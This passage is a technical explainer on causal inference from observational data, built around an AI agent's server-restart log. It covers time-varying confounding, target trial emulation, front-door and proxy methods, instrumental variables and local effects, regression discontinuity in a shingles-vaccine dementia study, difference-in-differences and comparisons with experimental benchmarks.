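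None of these methods can make up for a missing confounder. If severity is missing from the log, the propensity is 50% for every server. Outcome regression, propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator then all give recovery rates of 59% with a restart and 78% without, which would make restarts appear to lower the recovery rate by 19 points. An agent should not treat this agreement as confirmation, because all three estimates are wrong for the same reason.

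### Sequences of actions

An agent often takes several actions in a row and sees the results in between. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an early HIV drug. Doctors used patients' CD4 counts, a measure of immune health, to guide treatment. The count also predicts survival, so it is a confounder, but earlier doses of the drug had already changed it.

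Suppose operators flip a coin to decide whether to restart a server at the first alarm. An hour later, 20% of restarted servers and 60% of the others are still producing errors. Operators then restart 80% of the servers with errors and 20% of those without. This later restart raises the final recovery rate from 40% to 60% for servers with errors and from 90% to 95% for the others. The restart at the first alarm affects final recovery only by reducing errors an hour later.

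The agent wants to compare restarting twice with never restarting. If it ignores the errors, the second restart is confounded, and the recovery rates differ by about one point (77.5% and 76.4%). If it holds the errors fixed in a regression, the first restart seems to do nothing, because it affects recovery only through the errors. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* also warns of collider bias here. For instance, a failing disk might both cause errors and prevent recovery. Servers that still have errors after a restart would then be unusually likely to have failing disks.

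James Robins's g-formula solves the problem by letting the errors respond to the first action, instead of holding them fixed. Here l stands for whether the server has errors an hour later:

P(y | do(a₁), do(a₂)) = Σ_l P(l | a₁) P(y | a₁, l, a₂)

After a first restart, 20% of servers have errors. If operators restart every server again, recovery is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%. If nobody restarts anything, recovery is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 90% = 60%. Restarting twice therefore raises recovery by 28 percentage points. The same calculation works for strategies that react to events. Restarting at the first alarm, and again only if errors continue, gives 84% recovery.

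The formula requires each action to be as good as random given the recorded history. A hidden disk fault can affect both errors and recovery without biasing the result, as long as it influenced the operators only through the errors they saw. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* sets out an equivalent weighting method, which divides each outcome by the product of the probabilities of the actions taken. A server that was restarted twice despite having no errors had a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 probability of that treatment, so it counts ten times.

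### Designing the analysis like a trial

Even when researchers have recorded every confounder, they can introduce errors in how they set up a comparison. To avoid these errors, epidemiologists use target trial emulation. They describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who is eligible, which strategies it compares, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome. Then they match each element to the data. Eligibility, assignment to a strategy and the start of follow-up must all fall at the same moment, called time zero, as they do in a real trial.

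Immortal time can bias an estimate of an action's effect. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Nobody can win one after dying, so winners must have survived the years before their prize, which are called immortal time. If an analysis credits those years to the prize, the prize will seem to prolong life even if it doesn't.

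The same mistake can happen with a server log, in the opposite direction. Suppose operators wait ten minutes after each fault and then restart a random half of the servers that are still down, and that restarts do nothing. Of 1,000 servers, 400 recover in the first ten minutes. Operators restart 300 of the other 600, and half of the restarted servers and half of the remaining 300 recover later. The recovery rate is then 50% for servers that were restarted (150 of 300) and 79% for those that weren't (550 of 700). Restarts seem harmful because the group that wasn't restarted includes all 400 early recoveries.

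The simplest fix is to start measuring at ten minutes and include only servers that are still down. If the strategies have to start when the fault does, the agent can copy each record and assign one copy to each strategy. It stops following a copy once the real server no longer matches that copy's strategy, and gives more weight to similar copies that remain. All 400 early recoveries then count under both strategies. Of the 600 servers still down, 300 remain under each strategy and count double, so both have a 70% recovery rate.

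Another common mistake is to study people who are already on a treatment, because those it harmed early have often stopped taking it or died. Likewise, if nightly restarts ruin some servers within weeks, a comparison that starts a year later will include only the servers that survived.

These mistakes can cause bias larger than the effects researchers are looking for. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis in which long-term statin users had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users. A later study compared people just starting statins with people who weren't, and found no effect on cancer, in line with randomised trials. The paper also cites a review in which over 75% of 200 observational drug studies had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting points.

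*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) presents TARGET, a 21-item checklist for such studies. Researchers who follow it describe each element of the ideal trial alongside its counterpart in the data, and state and defend the assumption that no confounder is missing. The checklist is a guide to reporting, and Cashin and colleagues say it should not be used to score a study's quality. Following it also doesn't remove confounding, so an agent could specify time zero perfectly in the original server log and still estimate −19 points.

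### Going through a mechanism

If severity is missing, the agent may still be able to recover the effect by using a variable that lies between the action and the outcome. This is the front-door method. Suppose the log records whether each server's memory was free five minutes after the fault:

restart → free memory → recovery

Severity still affects both restarts and recovery, but nobody records it. Memory is free for 75% of restarted servers and 25% of the others. The log shows these recovery rates:

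| | Memory free | Memory full |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 67.5% | 33.5% |
| Left alone | 90% | 74% |

The agent first estimates the effect of restarts on memory. Nothing else connects the two, so it can attribute the full increase of 50 percentage points in the chance of free memory to the restart.

Next comes the effect of free memory on recovery. The back-door path here is free memory ← restart ← severity → recovery, and adjusting for restarts blocks it. Free memory raises recovery by 34 points among restarted servers and by 16 among the others. Each group contains half the servers, so the average is 25 points. Raising the chance of free memory by 50 points therefore raises recovery by 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points, which is the right answer. In general:

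P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(y | a′, m) P(a′)

where m is the state of the memory and a′ runs over both actions.

The method has three conditions. Restarts must affect recovery only by freeing memory, and not also by reloading a broken configuration file, for example. No hidden variable may affect both restarts and memory, as a severe fault would if it prompted restarts and made memory harder to free. Nothing may confound the effect of memory on recovery except through restarts. Wu and Robeva prove that the formula can't be relied on when the first condition fails. The other two can be relaxed in some graphs.

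### Using traces of the confounder

Sometimes the log contains signs of severity but not severity itself. Suppose a temperature alarm goes off in 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones. Adjusting for the alarm removes only part of the confounding, so restarts still seem to lower recovery by about 11 points.

Proximal inference uses two such traces, called proxies, to correct for each one's imperfections. Suppose users also complain about 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones. Among faults of equal severity, complaints and alarms are unrelated to each other and to restarts, and neither affects recovery.

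Among restarted servers, those with a complaint have an alarm rate 26 points higher than those without, and a recovery rate 20 points lower. Both gaps arise because servers with complaints more often have severe faults. So when a difference in severity raises the alarm rate by one point, it lowers the recovery rate by about 0.75 points. The alarm rate is 68% among restarted servers but 50% among all servers. If the restarted servers had the same mix of faults as all servers, their alarm rate would be 18 points lower, and their recovery rate would be 0.75 × 18 = 13.5 points higher, at 72.5%.

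Among servers left alone, the recovery rate is one point lower for each extra point on the alarm rate. Their alarm rate is 32%, so the same correction lowers their recovery rate from 78% to 60%. The agent has found the 12.5 points without observing severity.

Some of the conditions in this example can be relaxed. Complaints may influence the operators, for instance, as long as they don't affect recovery except through restarts. But the alarm mustn't influence the operators or respond to the restart, and severity must account for any link between complaints and alarms. The proxies also need enough distinct values to separate the levels of the hidden confounder. Two values are enough for severe and mild faults, but not for five kinds of fault that each behave differently. If complaints barely depended on severity, the agent would be dividing one tiny difference by another, and the estimate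 would be very noisy. Researchers have extended double machine learning to proxy methods, as Ahrens and colleagues note, but the agent still has to justify its choice of proxies using knowledge from outside the log.

### Letting an algorithm decide

Checking each method by hand is slow, and an effect may be identifiable through an unnamed combination of methods. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(a). They specify when an observation can be ignored, when an action can be ignored, and when observing an action can replace taking it. Whether a rule applies depends on which paths are blocked in a modified version of the graph. If the rules can remove every "do" from an expression, the agent can calculate the result from records.

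The rules are complete, meaning they can derive every effect that the graph and unlimited records determine. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives an algorithm that either returns a formula for the effect or establishes that none exists. It would report failure for the original server graph with severity hidden, but would return the front-door formula if memory were added. The agent's owners could therefore run it before collecting any data to find out which extra column in the log would make the effect identifiable.

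A negative result from the algorithm holds only under the graph's assumptions. Suppose the owners add a rota that affects restarts and has no other connection to severity or recovery. The average effect still wouldn't be identifiable from the graph, because the graph doesn't limit how differently servers might respond to a restart. With a further assumption about those responses, the owners could use the rota to get an estimate.

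The algorithm also takes the graph as given. Shpitser and Pearl expect it to come from a human expert or from experiments, and Wu and Robeva point out that researchers rarely know a whole system in enough detail to draw one. The back-door and front-door criteria are useful partly because they can be applied with less knowledge of the graph. For servers, some arrows could come from the source code and others from interviews with the operators. If an operator forgets to mention that she listens to the fans, the graph will leave that out, and the algorithm will return a formula that is wrong for the servers even though it follows from the graph.

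## What can natural variation recover?

If some operators restart servers more readily than others and shifts are assigned at random, the agent can compare shifts instead of comparing restarted servers with the rest. It can do this even if operators base their decisions on something the log omits, such as the sound of the fans.

Economists call this a natural experiment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021) gives the background to a Nobel prize that David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared for work on such experiments. It stresses that researchers must understand the process that decided who got which treatment. They then don't need a full list of confounders, but they do need detailed knowledge of the particular lottery, law or rota that assigned the treatment.

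### The rota as an instrument

An eager crew and a cautious crew each work half the shifts. Eager operators restart 95% of servers with severe faults and 35% of those with mild ones, while cautious operators restart 65% and 5%. These rates average to the 80% and 20% in the original log.

| | Eager crew | Cautious crew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart rate, severe faults | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
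| Restart rate, mild faults | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| Restart rate, all faults | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Recovery rate, all faults | 70.375% | 66.625% | 3.75 points |

The agent doesn't know severity, so it sees only the last two rows. Putting the eager crew on shift raises recovery by 3.75 points. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat effect because it measures the effect of the assignment rather than the treatment. The eager crew restarts only 30 more servers in every hundred, so if those extra restarts account for the whole difference in recovery, their average effect is 3.75 / 0.30 = 12.5 points, the same as a coin-flip experiment would give.

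The rota works as an instrument, a source of natural variation that changes the action and affects the outcome only through that action. The agent can check from the log that the rota changes the restart rate and that both crews faced similar faults, as far as the log describes them. It can't check that the crews differ only in how often they restart servers.

Suppose eager operators are also more skilled, and this adds 3 points to the recovery rate on their shifts. The difference in recovery is then 6.75 points, and dividing it by the 0.30 difference in restart rates gives an estimate of 22.5 points. This is 10 points too high, because the 3 points due to skill are also divided by 0.30. If the crews' restart rates had differed by only 3 points, the same skill advantage would have added 100 points to the estimate.

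An instrument that barely shifts the action, which economists call a weak instrument, also makes estimates noisy. With 10,000 faults, the standard error of the rota estimate is about 3 points, versus 0.9 points for the misleading comparison of restarted and unrestarted servers. If restart rates differed by only 3 points, the rota estimate's standard error would be about 32 points.

### Whose effect does an instrument give?

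The rota gave the average effect for all faults only because the crews' restart rates differed by the same 30 points for severe and mild faults. Suppose instead that both crews restart 20% of servers with mild faults and differ only on severe ones. Restart rates then differ by 15 points overall and recovery rates by 3, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20 points. That is the correct effect for severe faults, but it gives no information about the effect for mild ones.

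Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what such a ratio measures when the action helps some cases more than others. Let Z be 1 on eager shifts and 0 on cautious ones. Every server has two potential actions, A(1) and A(0), which record whether the eager crew and the cautious crew would restart it. The theorem has two conditions:

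- Z is independent of both potential actions and both potential outcomes, and it changes the share of servers that get a restart.
- Z never shifts different servers in opposite directions. In this case, the eager crew would restart every server that the cautious crew would. This condition is called monotonicity.

It follows that

[E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)] / [E(A | Z = 1) − E(A | Z = 0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A(1) = 1, A(0) = 0]

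The right-hand side is the local average treatment effect. It is the average effect among compliers, the servers that only the eager crew would restart. The rota makes no difference to what happens to servers that both crews would restart (always-takers) or that neither would (never-takers), so they add nothing to the gap in recovery. That gap therefore equals the compliers' share of all servers times their average effect. The gap in restart rates equals the compliers' share, so dividing the recovery gap by it gives their average effect.

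Monotonicity can be hard to defend for a rota. Imbens and Angrist describe two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. Even if one admits more people overall, she may reject some whom the other would accept, because the two officials weigh the criteria differently. Imbens and Angrist conclude that their theorem probably can't be used there, even though the choice of official meets the other conditions for a valid instrument. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) raises a similar doubt about studies that use the random assignment of judges to estimate how prison affects reoffending.

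The server agent could get the wrong sign this way. Suppose one crew restarts 60% of severe faults and 80% of mild ones, and another restarts 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones. The first crew restarts more servers overall (70% against 50%), but its servers recover slightly less often (68% against 68.5%). Dividing the difference in recovery by the difference in restarts gives an estimated effect of −2.5 points, although restarts help with both kinds of fault. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) shows that the error is small if there are only a few cases that the second crew would restart and the first would not. An agent could get some idea of how many there are by asking both crews how they would handle the same past faults.

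Even when every condition holds, two instruments can produce different estimates. Suppose the restart tool breaks at random for a few hours. The restart rate falls from 50% to zero, and recovery falls from 68.5% to 60%. The ratio, 8.5 / 0.50, is 17 points, the effect on the servers that operators would normally restart. On another day, a faulty script restarts every server that has a problem. Recovery rises from 68.5% to 72.5%, and the ratio, 4 / 0.50, is 8 points, the effect on the servers that operators would normally leave alone.

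| Source of variation | Change in restart rate | Change in recovery | Estimated effect | Which faults it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews differ on all faults | 30 points | 3.75 points | 12.5 points | Those on which the crews differ, half of them severe |
| Crews differ on severe faults only | 15 points | 3 points | 20 points | Severe ones on which the crews differ |
| Restart tool breaks | 50 points | 8.5 points | 17 points | Those that normally get a restart |
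| Script restarts everything | 50 points | 4 points | 8 points | Those that normally don't |

An agent that must set a policy for every fault needs to know which of these effects it has estimated. Suppose each restart disrupts users as much as losing 10 points of recovery would. An agent that applied the 20-point figure to every fault would also restart servers with mild faults, gaining 5 points of recovery each time but causing disruption equivalent to losing 10. But if its owners want it to decide only the cases on which the crews disagree, it should use the compliers' effect.

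Extending an effect estimated for compliers to the whole population requires more information or another assumption. The simplest assumption is that the action has the same effect in every case, which makes the local effect equal to the population average, as *Efficient Covariate Balancing for the Local Average Treatment Effect* (2020) notes. But operators who save restarts for the servers that need them most believe that the effects differ.

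The agent could instead use an instrument with many levels. If operators ranged from very cautious to very eager, the agent could compare each with the next and estimate the effect on the servers those two operators would treat differently. Economists call these estimated effects marginal treatment effects. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) explains that a suitable weighted average of them gives the population average. Without further assumptions, this works only if the instrument covers the whole range from nobody being treated to everybody being treated, and most instruments don't. The broken tool and the faulty script together cover that range. Each gives the effect for half of all faults, so the agent can average 17 and 8 to get the population average of 12.5.

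Differences of this kind may explain why natural experiments often gave larger estimates of schooling's effect on earnings than simple comparisons did, a pattern the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts. In a simple comparison using US census data, each extra year of school goes with about 7% higher earnings. Economists expected the true effect to be smaller, because able people tend both to stay in school longer and to earn more. But a law that raises the school-leaving age affects only people who would otherwise have left early, and an extra year may raise their earnings more than it would raise other people's.

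### A birthday cutoff and dementia

Many rules treat people differently on either side of a cutoff. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. This recovers the effect for cases near the cutoff, assuming that everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly there. If crossing the cutoff changes the chance of treatment but doesn't fully determine it, the cutoff serves as an instrument, and the result applies to compliers near the cutoff.

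Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, used this design to test whether a shingles vaccine prevents dementia. Simple comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people are hard to trust, because those who get vaccinated may take better care of their health in ways that medical records don't capture. But when Wales began its vaccination programme on 1 September 2013, it offered the vaccine only to people born on or after 2 September 1933. People who turned 80 just before the programme began never became eligible, although they were almost the same age as those who turned 80 just after.

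The main analysis used the health records of 282,541 adults who had no dementia diagnosis when the programme began. Over the next seven years, 35,307 of them were diagnosed with dementia. At the cutoff, the share who ever got the vaccine jumped from 0.01% to 47.2%. Eyting and colleagues fitted a line to the dementia rate by week of birth on each side of the cutoff, giving more weight to births near it, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. They did this because dementia becomes more common with age, so comparing the average rates of the older and younger groups would be misleading.

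Eligibility reduced the probability of a dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.7). The vaccine itself reduced it by 3.5 points (0.6 to 7.1), or about a fifth. This is larger than the 2.8 points given by dividing 1.3 by 0.472, because the eligibility estimate used birth dates within about 134 weeks of the cutoff and the vaccine estimate used those within about 91 weeks.

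Almost nobody on the ineligible side got the vaccine, so nearly everyone vaccinated near the cutoff was a complier. The estimate therefore applies to people of about 80 who accept a vaccine when offered one. We can't infer from it what the vaccine would have done for those who declined it, or for people of 65.

A hidden confounder could produce this result only if it also changed abruptly for people born around 2 September 1933. The most plausible candidate is another policy with the same cutoff. Eyting and colleagues looked for signs of one in several ways:

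- They repeated the analysis for 2 September in other birth years and found a significant effect only for 1933.
- They compared the same two groups over the seven years before the programme and found no difference in dementia.
- They found no jump at the cutoff in education or in the use of other preventive care.
- They tested other common causes of illness and death and generally found no effect.

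The design also estimated that the vaccine reduces the chance of getting shingles by 37%, which is similar to what randomised trials had already found.

These checks make confounding an unlikely explanation, but chance is harder to dismiss, because the confidence interval for dementia comes close to zero. Other data also point to an effect. The researchers had found, using death certificates from England and Wales, that eligibility prevented about one in 20 deaths from dementia over nine years. About 95% of the two countries' population lives in England, so this was largely a new group of people. Australia introduced free vaccination with a similar birthday cutoff, and *Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* describes the same team's study of records from 65 general practices there. *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease* reports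 that the vaccine appeared to prevent or delay dementia in both Wales and Australia, and that in Wales it also reduced diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment.

Without the cutoff, differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't can bias the estimate. *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia*, a more conventional study, compared 65,800 Californians who had received a newer shingles vaccine with 263,200 who hadn't. After adjusting for recorded differences, it found a 51% lower risk of dementia. The reduction was only 27% when the comparison was with people who had received a vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough. This drop suggests that much of the first figure reflected the kind of people who get vaccinated. The results needn't match those from Wales, since the newer vaccine may be more effective than the one used there.

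*Association Between Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Risk*, a review of 13 studies, found that the natural experiments and the ordinary observational studies showed an association in the same direction, but concluded that only prospective or randomised studies could establish causation. That seems too cautious about the natural experiments, which don't share the ordinary studies' main weakness. A randomised trial would still be useful, particularly for the newer vaccine and for younger people.

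### Comparing changes over time

When a policy changes in one place but not in another, difference-in-differences compares how much the outcome changed in each. Suppose one data centre switches from restarting no faulty servers to restarting all of them, and its recovery rate rises from 60% to 75.5%. At a second data centre, where the restart policy stays the same, the recovery rate rises from 55% to 58% because of a software update that both sites received. Subtracting the second change from the first gives 15.5 − 3 = 12.5 percentage points.

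The method assumes parallel trends, which means that without the new policy, the recovery rates at the two sites would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The agent can check whether the rates moved together in the past, but it can't observe how the first site's rate would have changed without the policy. If managers introduced restarts after an unusually bad month, recovery would probably have improved anyway, and the estimate would include that improvement in the effect of restarts. If the assumption holds, the method estimates the average effect at the site that changed its policy, which may have a different mix of faults from other sites.

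The best-known example is a 1994 study of the minimum wage by Card and Alan Krueger. They compared employment in two neighbouring US states after one raised its minimum wage, and found no loss of jobs in that state. Most economists at the time expected a substantial loss. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, later research has generally found that minimum wages have a limited negative effect on employment, though this does not mean that they never reduce it.

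Eyting and colleagues checked their result with a version of difference-in-differences. They compared the jump in dementia at 2 September 1933 with any jumps at 2 September in earlier birth years. People born just before and just after 2 September might always differ, perhaps because of when they started school, and this comparison removes that difference if it is about the same each year. The estimated reduction was 3.1 points, close to the original 3.5.

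When no single site makes a good comparison, researchers can combine several using the synthetic control method. Suppose recovery at the first data centre was 60%, 64% and 62% in the three months before its policy changed. Over the same months, it was 50%, 56% and 54% at a second site and 70%, 72% and 70% at a third. Neither site is close to the first, but their average matches it exactly. If their rates are 58% and 72% in the month after the change, the average is 65%. If the first site's rate that month is 77.5%, the estimated effect of the change there is 12.5 percentage points.

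This method assumes that a mixture which matched the site in the past would have continued to match it. Three months of data is weak evidence for that, because with enough sites to choose from, some mixture will fit three numbers by luck. A longer history makes this less likely. The agent can also build a synthetic control for each unchanged site, as if that site had changed its policy. If gaps of 12.5 points are common at those sites, the gap at the first site isn't good evidence that restarts work.

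### Genes as instruments

Each parent passes on one of two copies of most genes, and which copy a child gets is close to random. Epidemiologists use this variation in a method called Mendelian randomisation, with inherited variants as instruments for things that are hard to assign in a trial, such as long-term cholesterol levels or drinking habits.

Suppose people with a certain genetic variant have cholesterol 0.5 units lower on average than everyone else, and 4% of them have a heart attack by a certain age, compared with 5% of everyone else. Dividing the difference in heart attacks by the difference in cholesterol gives a reduction of 2 percentage points per unit of cholesterol. Diet and exercise may affect both cholesterol and heart attacks, but they don't affect which variant a person inherits.

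The main untestable assumption is that the variant affects heart attacks only through cholesterol. Many genes do several things, and if this one also lowered blood pressure, the estimate would be too large. A variant may also be more common in some populations, which may differ in diet or medical care. Comparing siblings deals with this second problem, because siblings inherit their variants at random from the same parents.

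The genetic estimate may also differ from a drug's effect, because a variant may lower cholesterol slightly from birth, whereas a drug may lower it a lot from the age of 60. If damage to the arteries builds up over decades, the estimate will overstate the benefit of taking the drug for a few years. As with other instruments, if the effect varies between people, the estimate gives more weight to those whose cholesterol the variant changes most.

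### Natural variation in an agent's records

The server agent might not need a designed rota, because computer systems already contain a lot of accidental variation. Queues process some requests before others, load balancers spread work across machines, and engineers release updates to different sites on different days.

*Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a queue at the social network LinkedIn. LinkedIn notifies people about their contacts' birthdays and new jobs, but it can't send every notification at once. During the delay, researchers can compare people whose contacts have been notified with people whose contacts are still waiting, which shows how receiving a message affects a member's activity. The comparison works only if the order of the queue is unrelated to how active those people would have been anyway, so it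 would give the wrong answer if LinkedIn notified the contacts of its most active members first.

Sudden shocks can also reveal what an action causes. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) asked how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations happen only because of the recommendation. Someone who looks at a pair of boots and clicks on a recommended pair of gloves might have searched for gloves anyway, because it's winter. They found over 4,000 products whose visits suddenly surged while direct visits to the products recommended beside them did not. They concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on those recommendations would probably have happened without the recommendations.

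A follow-up method, the *Split-door criterion* (2016), makes the search for such cases more systematic. It separates visits to a recommended product into those that come through the recommendation and those that come directly, for example from a search. If direct visits are unrelated to traffic on the first product's page over some period, shared demand probably isn't driving both. An agent could run that test over a whole log. But the method assumes that any hidden cause of recommended clicks would also show up in direct visits.

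An outage of the restart tool is a good instrument only if its cause doesn't otherwise affect recovery. A network failure that both breaks the tool and stops servers from recovering doesn't meet this condition. With staggered releases, the agent must avoid comparing sites that are just getting an update with sites that already have it. Suppose an update raises recovery to 5 points above the original level in its first month and 10 points above it in its second. If one site gets the update in January and another in February, both improve by 5 points in February, so comparing their changes that month would wrongly suggest that the update does nothing.

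Natural variation is easiest to trust when a program made the decisions and the agent has its code. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, point out that a program's decision can depend only on its inputs, so any variation in decisions among cases with the same inputs is random. If the program has no random element, the agent can still compare cases on either side of its thresholds, as with the birthday cutoff. Narita and Yata's method runs the program many times on slightly altered inputs to find the cases where a small change could have changed the decision.

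One study examined US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government allocated by a fixed rule. A simple regression suggested that each extra million dollars let a hospital take in 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. A comparison of hospitals near the rule's thresholds found little or no effect, and some estimates were slightly negative. The simple regression was probably misleading because the hospitals that received funding already differed from the rest.

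*Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, by Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues, tested a similar idea on a problem much like the server agent's. Microsoft's Azure cloud service had to decide how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. It had always waited ten minutes, so the researchers could use the logs to work out how each shorter wait would have turned out. To test their method, they hid the outcomes of all but one randomly chosen wait for each machine, then used what remained to estimate how well a new policy would do. With 3,500 records, the median error was 8%.

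The same approach gave misleading estimates for load balancing and caching, even though those systems made many random choices. It assumes that one decision doesn't affect the conditions for the next, but sending a request to a server makes that server busier. If a log of evenly spread requests showed that one server was the fastest, an agent that then sent every request there would overload it. So even a log of truly random choices may not show what would happen under a very different policy.

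An agent could find many candidate instruments by itself, but it couldn't verify most of them from the log. For example, it could easily notice that restarts are more common on Tuesdays. To use Tuesdays as an instrument, though, it would have to know that nothing else about Tuesdays affects recovery, and it would probably need to ask the people who run the site. Owners can avoid much of this uncertainty by deliberately adding randomness to the agent's choices.

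### Learning policies with instruments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring the most reward over time, and offline reinforcement learning does this using only stored data. Most offline methods assume there are no hidden confounders. Since about 2021, several groups have used instruments to relax that assumption.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sets airline ticket prices. Holidays raise both demand and prices, so the agent might infer from past data that higher prices sell more tickets. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they affect ticket sales only through prices.

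These methods often look for a model whose errors average out to the same value at every level of the instrument. In the server example, let b be the effect of a restart. Subtracting b times the restart rate from the recovery rate should leave the same baseline for both crews:

70.375 − 0.65b = 66.625 − 0.35b

This gives b = 12.5. With many possible actions and situations, a neural network can replace b, but the instrument must vary enough to distinguish their effects. With a rota that has only two kinds of crew, we can estimate one number, but not the separate effects of waiting one, two or nine minutes before a reboot, unless we make further assumptions.

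When an agent takes many actions in a row, hidden factors can affect not only its rewards but also the situations it meets next. Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use instruments to learn how actions change the situation and then plan with the result. Their model avoids the problem of compliers by assuming that the influence of hidden factors is added to an action's effect without changing that effect. In the server log, hidden severity does change the effect, because a restart adds 20 points for severe faults and 5 for mild ones. If the crews differed only on severe faults, such a model would predict a 20-point gain for every server.

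Other work extends the approach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) derives a new version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. In *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) estimate how well a policy would do over an unlimited number of steps, and apply their estimator to data from a large short-video platform. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) combine datasets from different settings, so that an instrument in one can make up for its absence in another. Their agent then finds the lowest value that the data leave plausible for each policy, and chooses the policy for which it is highest.

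Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations where researchers built in a valid instrument. These simulations show that the algorithms can learn good policies when the assumptions hold, but not how often real logs contain a suitable instrument. Shao acknowledges that real applications may not meet the assumptions, in which case the effects of the agent's actions may not be identifiable at all.

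## How often do these estimates match experiments?

An agent with only a log can't check its estimates against the truth, but researchers sometimes can. They use observational data to estimate an effect that an experiment has already measured, then compare the two results. Some of these estimates have matched the experiment almost exactly, while others have been wrong by several times the size of the effect.

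### Methods that agree with each other

The best-known comparison dates from 1986, when the economist Robert LaLonde studied National Supported Work, a US programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training. Its organisers chose at random who got a place. In LaLonde's sample, training raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886 and women's by $851. He then compared the trainees with people from two national surveys instead of the control group, as he would have had to do without an experiment.

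Most of the survey members were much better off than the trainees. Imbens and Xu (2025) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. LaLonde tried several ways of adjusting for age, education, race and earlier earnings. His estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, which would mean training had reduced earnings. Checking how well each model fitted the data did little to help him pick out the good ones.

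In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba replied with a more optimistic analysis. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the experiment showed a gain of $1,794. They discarded survey members who didn't resemble any trainee, then used propensity scores to compare the trainees with those who remained. Their estimates came close to the experimental result.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with a range of modern methods. Before any adjustment, the trained men earned $8,497 less than the men in the larger survey. After adjustment, every method gave a positive effect, and several came near the experimental figure of $1,794. Imbens and Xu then narrowed the comparison to 164 trained men and 164 similar men from the survey. The estimates were now closer together and centred on $1,911, the experimental figure for this narrower group.

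The smaller survey worked less well. With 80 trained men and 80 similar survey members, the estimates were all negative, while the experiment gave $306. The samples were so small that chance could explain the gap. Imbens and Xu also reanalyzed LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, which lacked data on 1974 earnings. Once they had ensured overlap, most modern methods again gave similar estimates, but most of these were negative.

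As with the server log, several methods can agree and still be wrong. Imbens and Xu therefore used a placebo test to look for evidence of unconfoundedness, estimating the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The experimental estimate was near zero, as it should be. Every observational estimate was large and negative, even in the narrowed samples and with the survey data that had produced the correct estimate for 1978.

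The failed test doesn't prove that the 1978 estimates are confounded. To run it, Imbens and Xu had to stop adjusting for 1975 earnings, and that adjustment may be why the main analysis gave the correct answer. But someone without the experimental results would have had little reason to trust that answer. Researchers have mostly tested new methods on the one combination of trainees and survey that gives good results. Imbens and Xu describe that combination as an apparent outlier and think that relying on it may have made researchers too confident.

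The average also hid larger errors about individuals. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of training for men with each trainee's recorded characteristics. These estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full larger survey, where over a quarter were negative. An agent that used the survey estimates to decide whom to train would have turned away many men who stood to gain, even though its estimate of the average effect was about right.

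Small decisions by the analyst can also matter. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, repeated the analysis with a different rule for dropping men who had no good match. For the smaller survey, their rule kept more of the sample, and three of their four methods then gave estimates of about $1,000 instead of negative ones. The experimental benchmark was $1,775.

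### Drug trials and the problem of matching the question

One training programme can't show how often these methods succeed. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang and Schneeweiss tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. For each trial, they found patients who had just started one of two drugs, applied the trial's entry rules as far as the records allowed, and matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics. They registered each plan publicly before looking at how the drugs related to outcomes, so they couldn't keep changing an analysis until it matched the trial.

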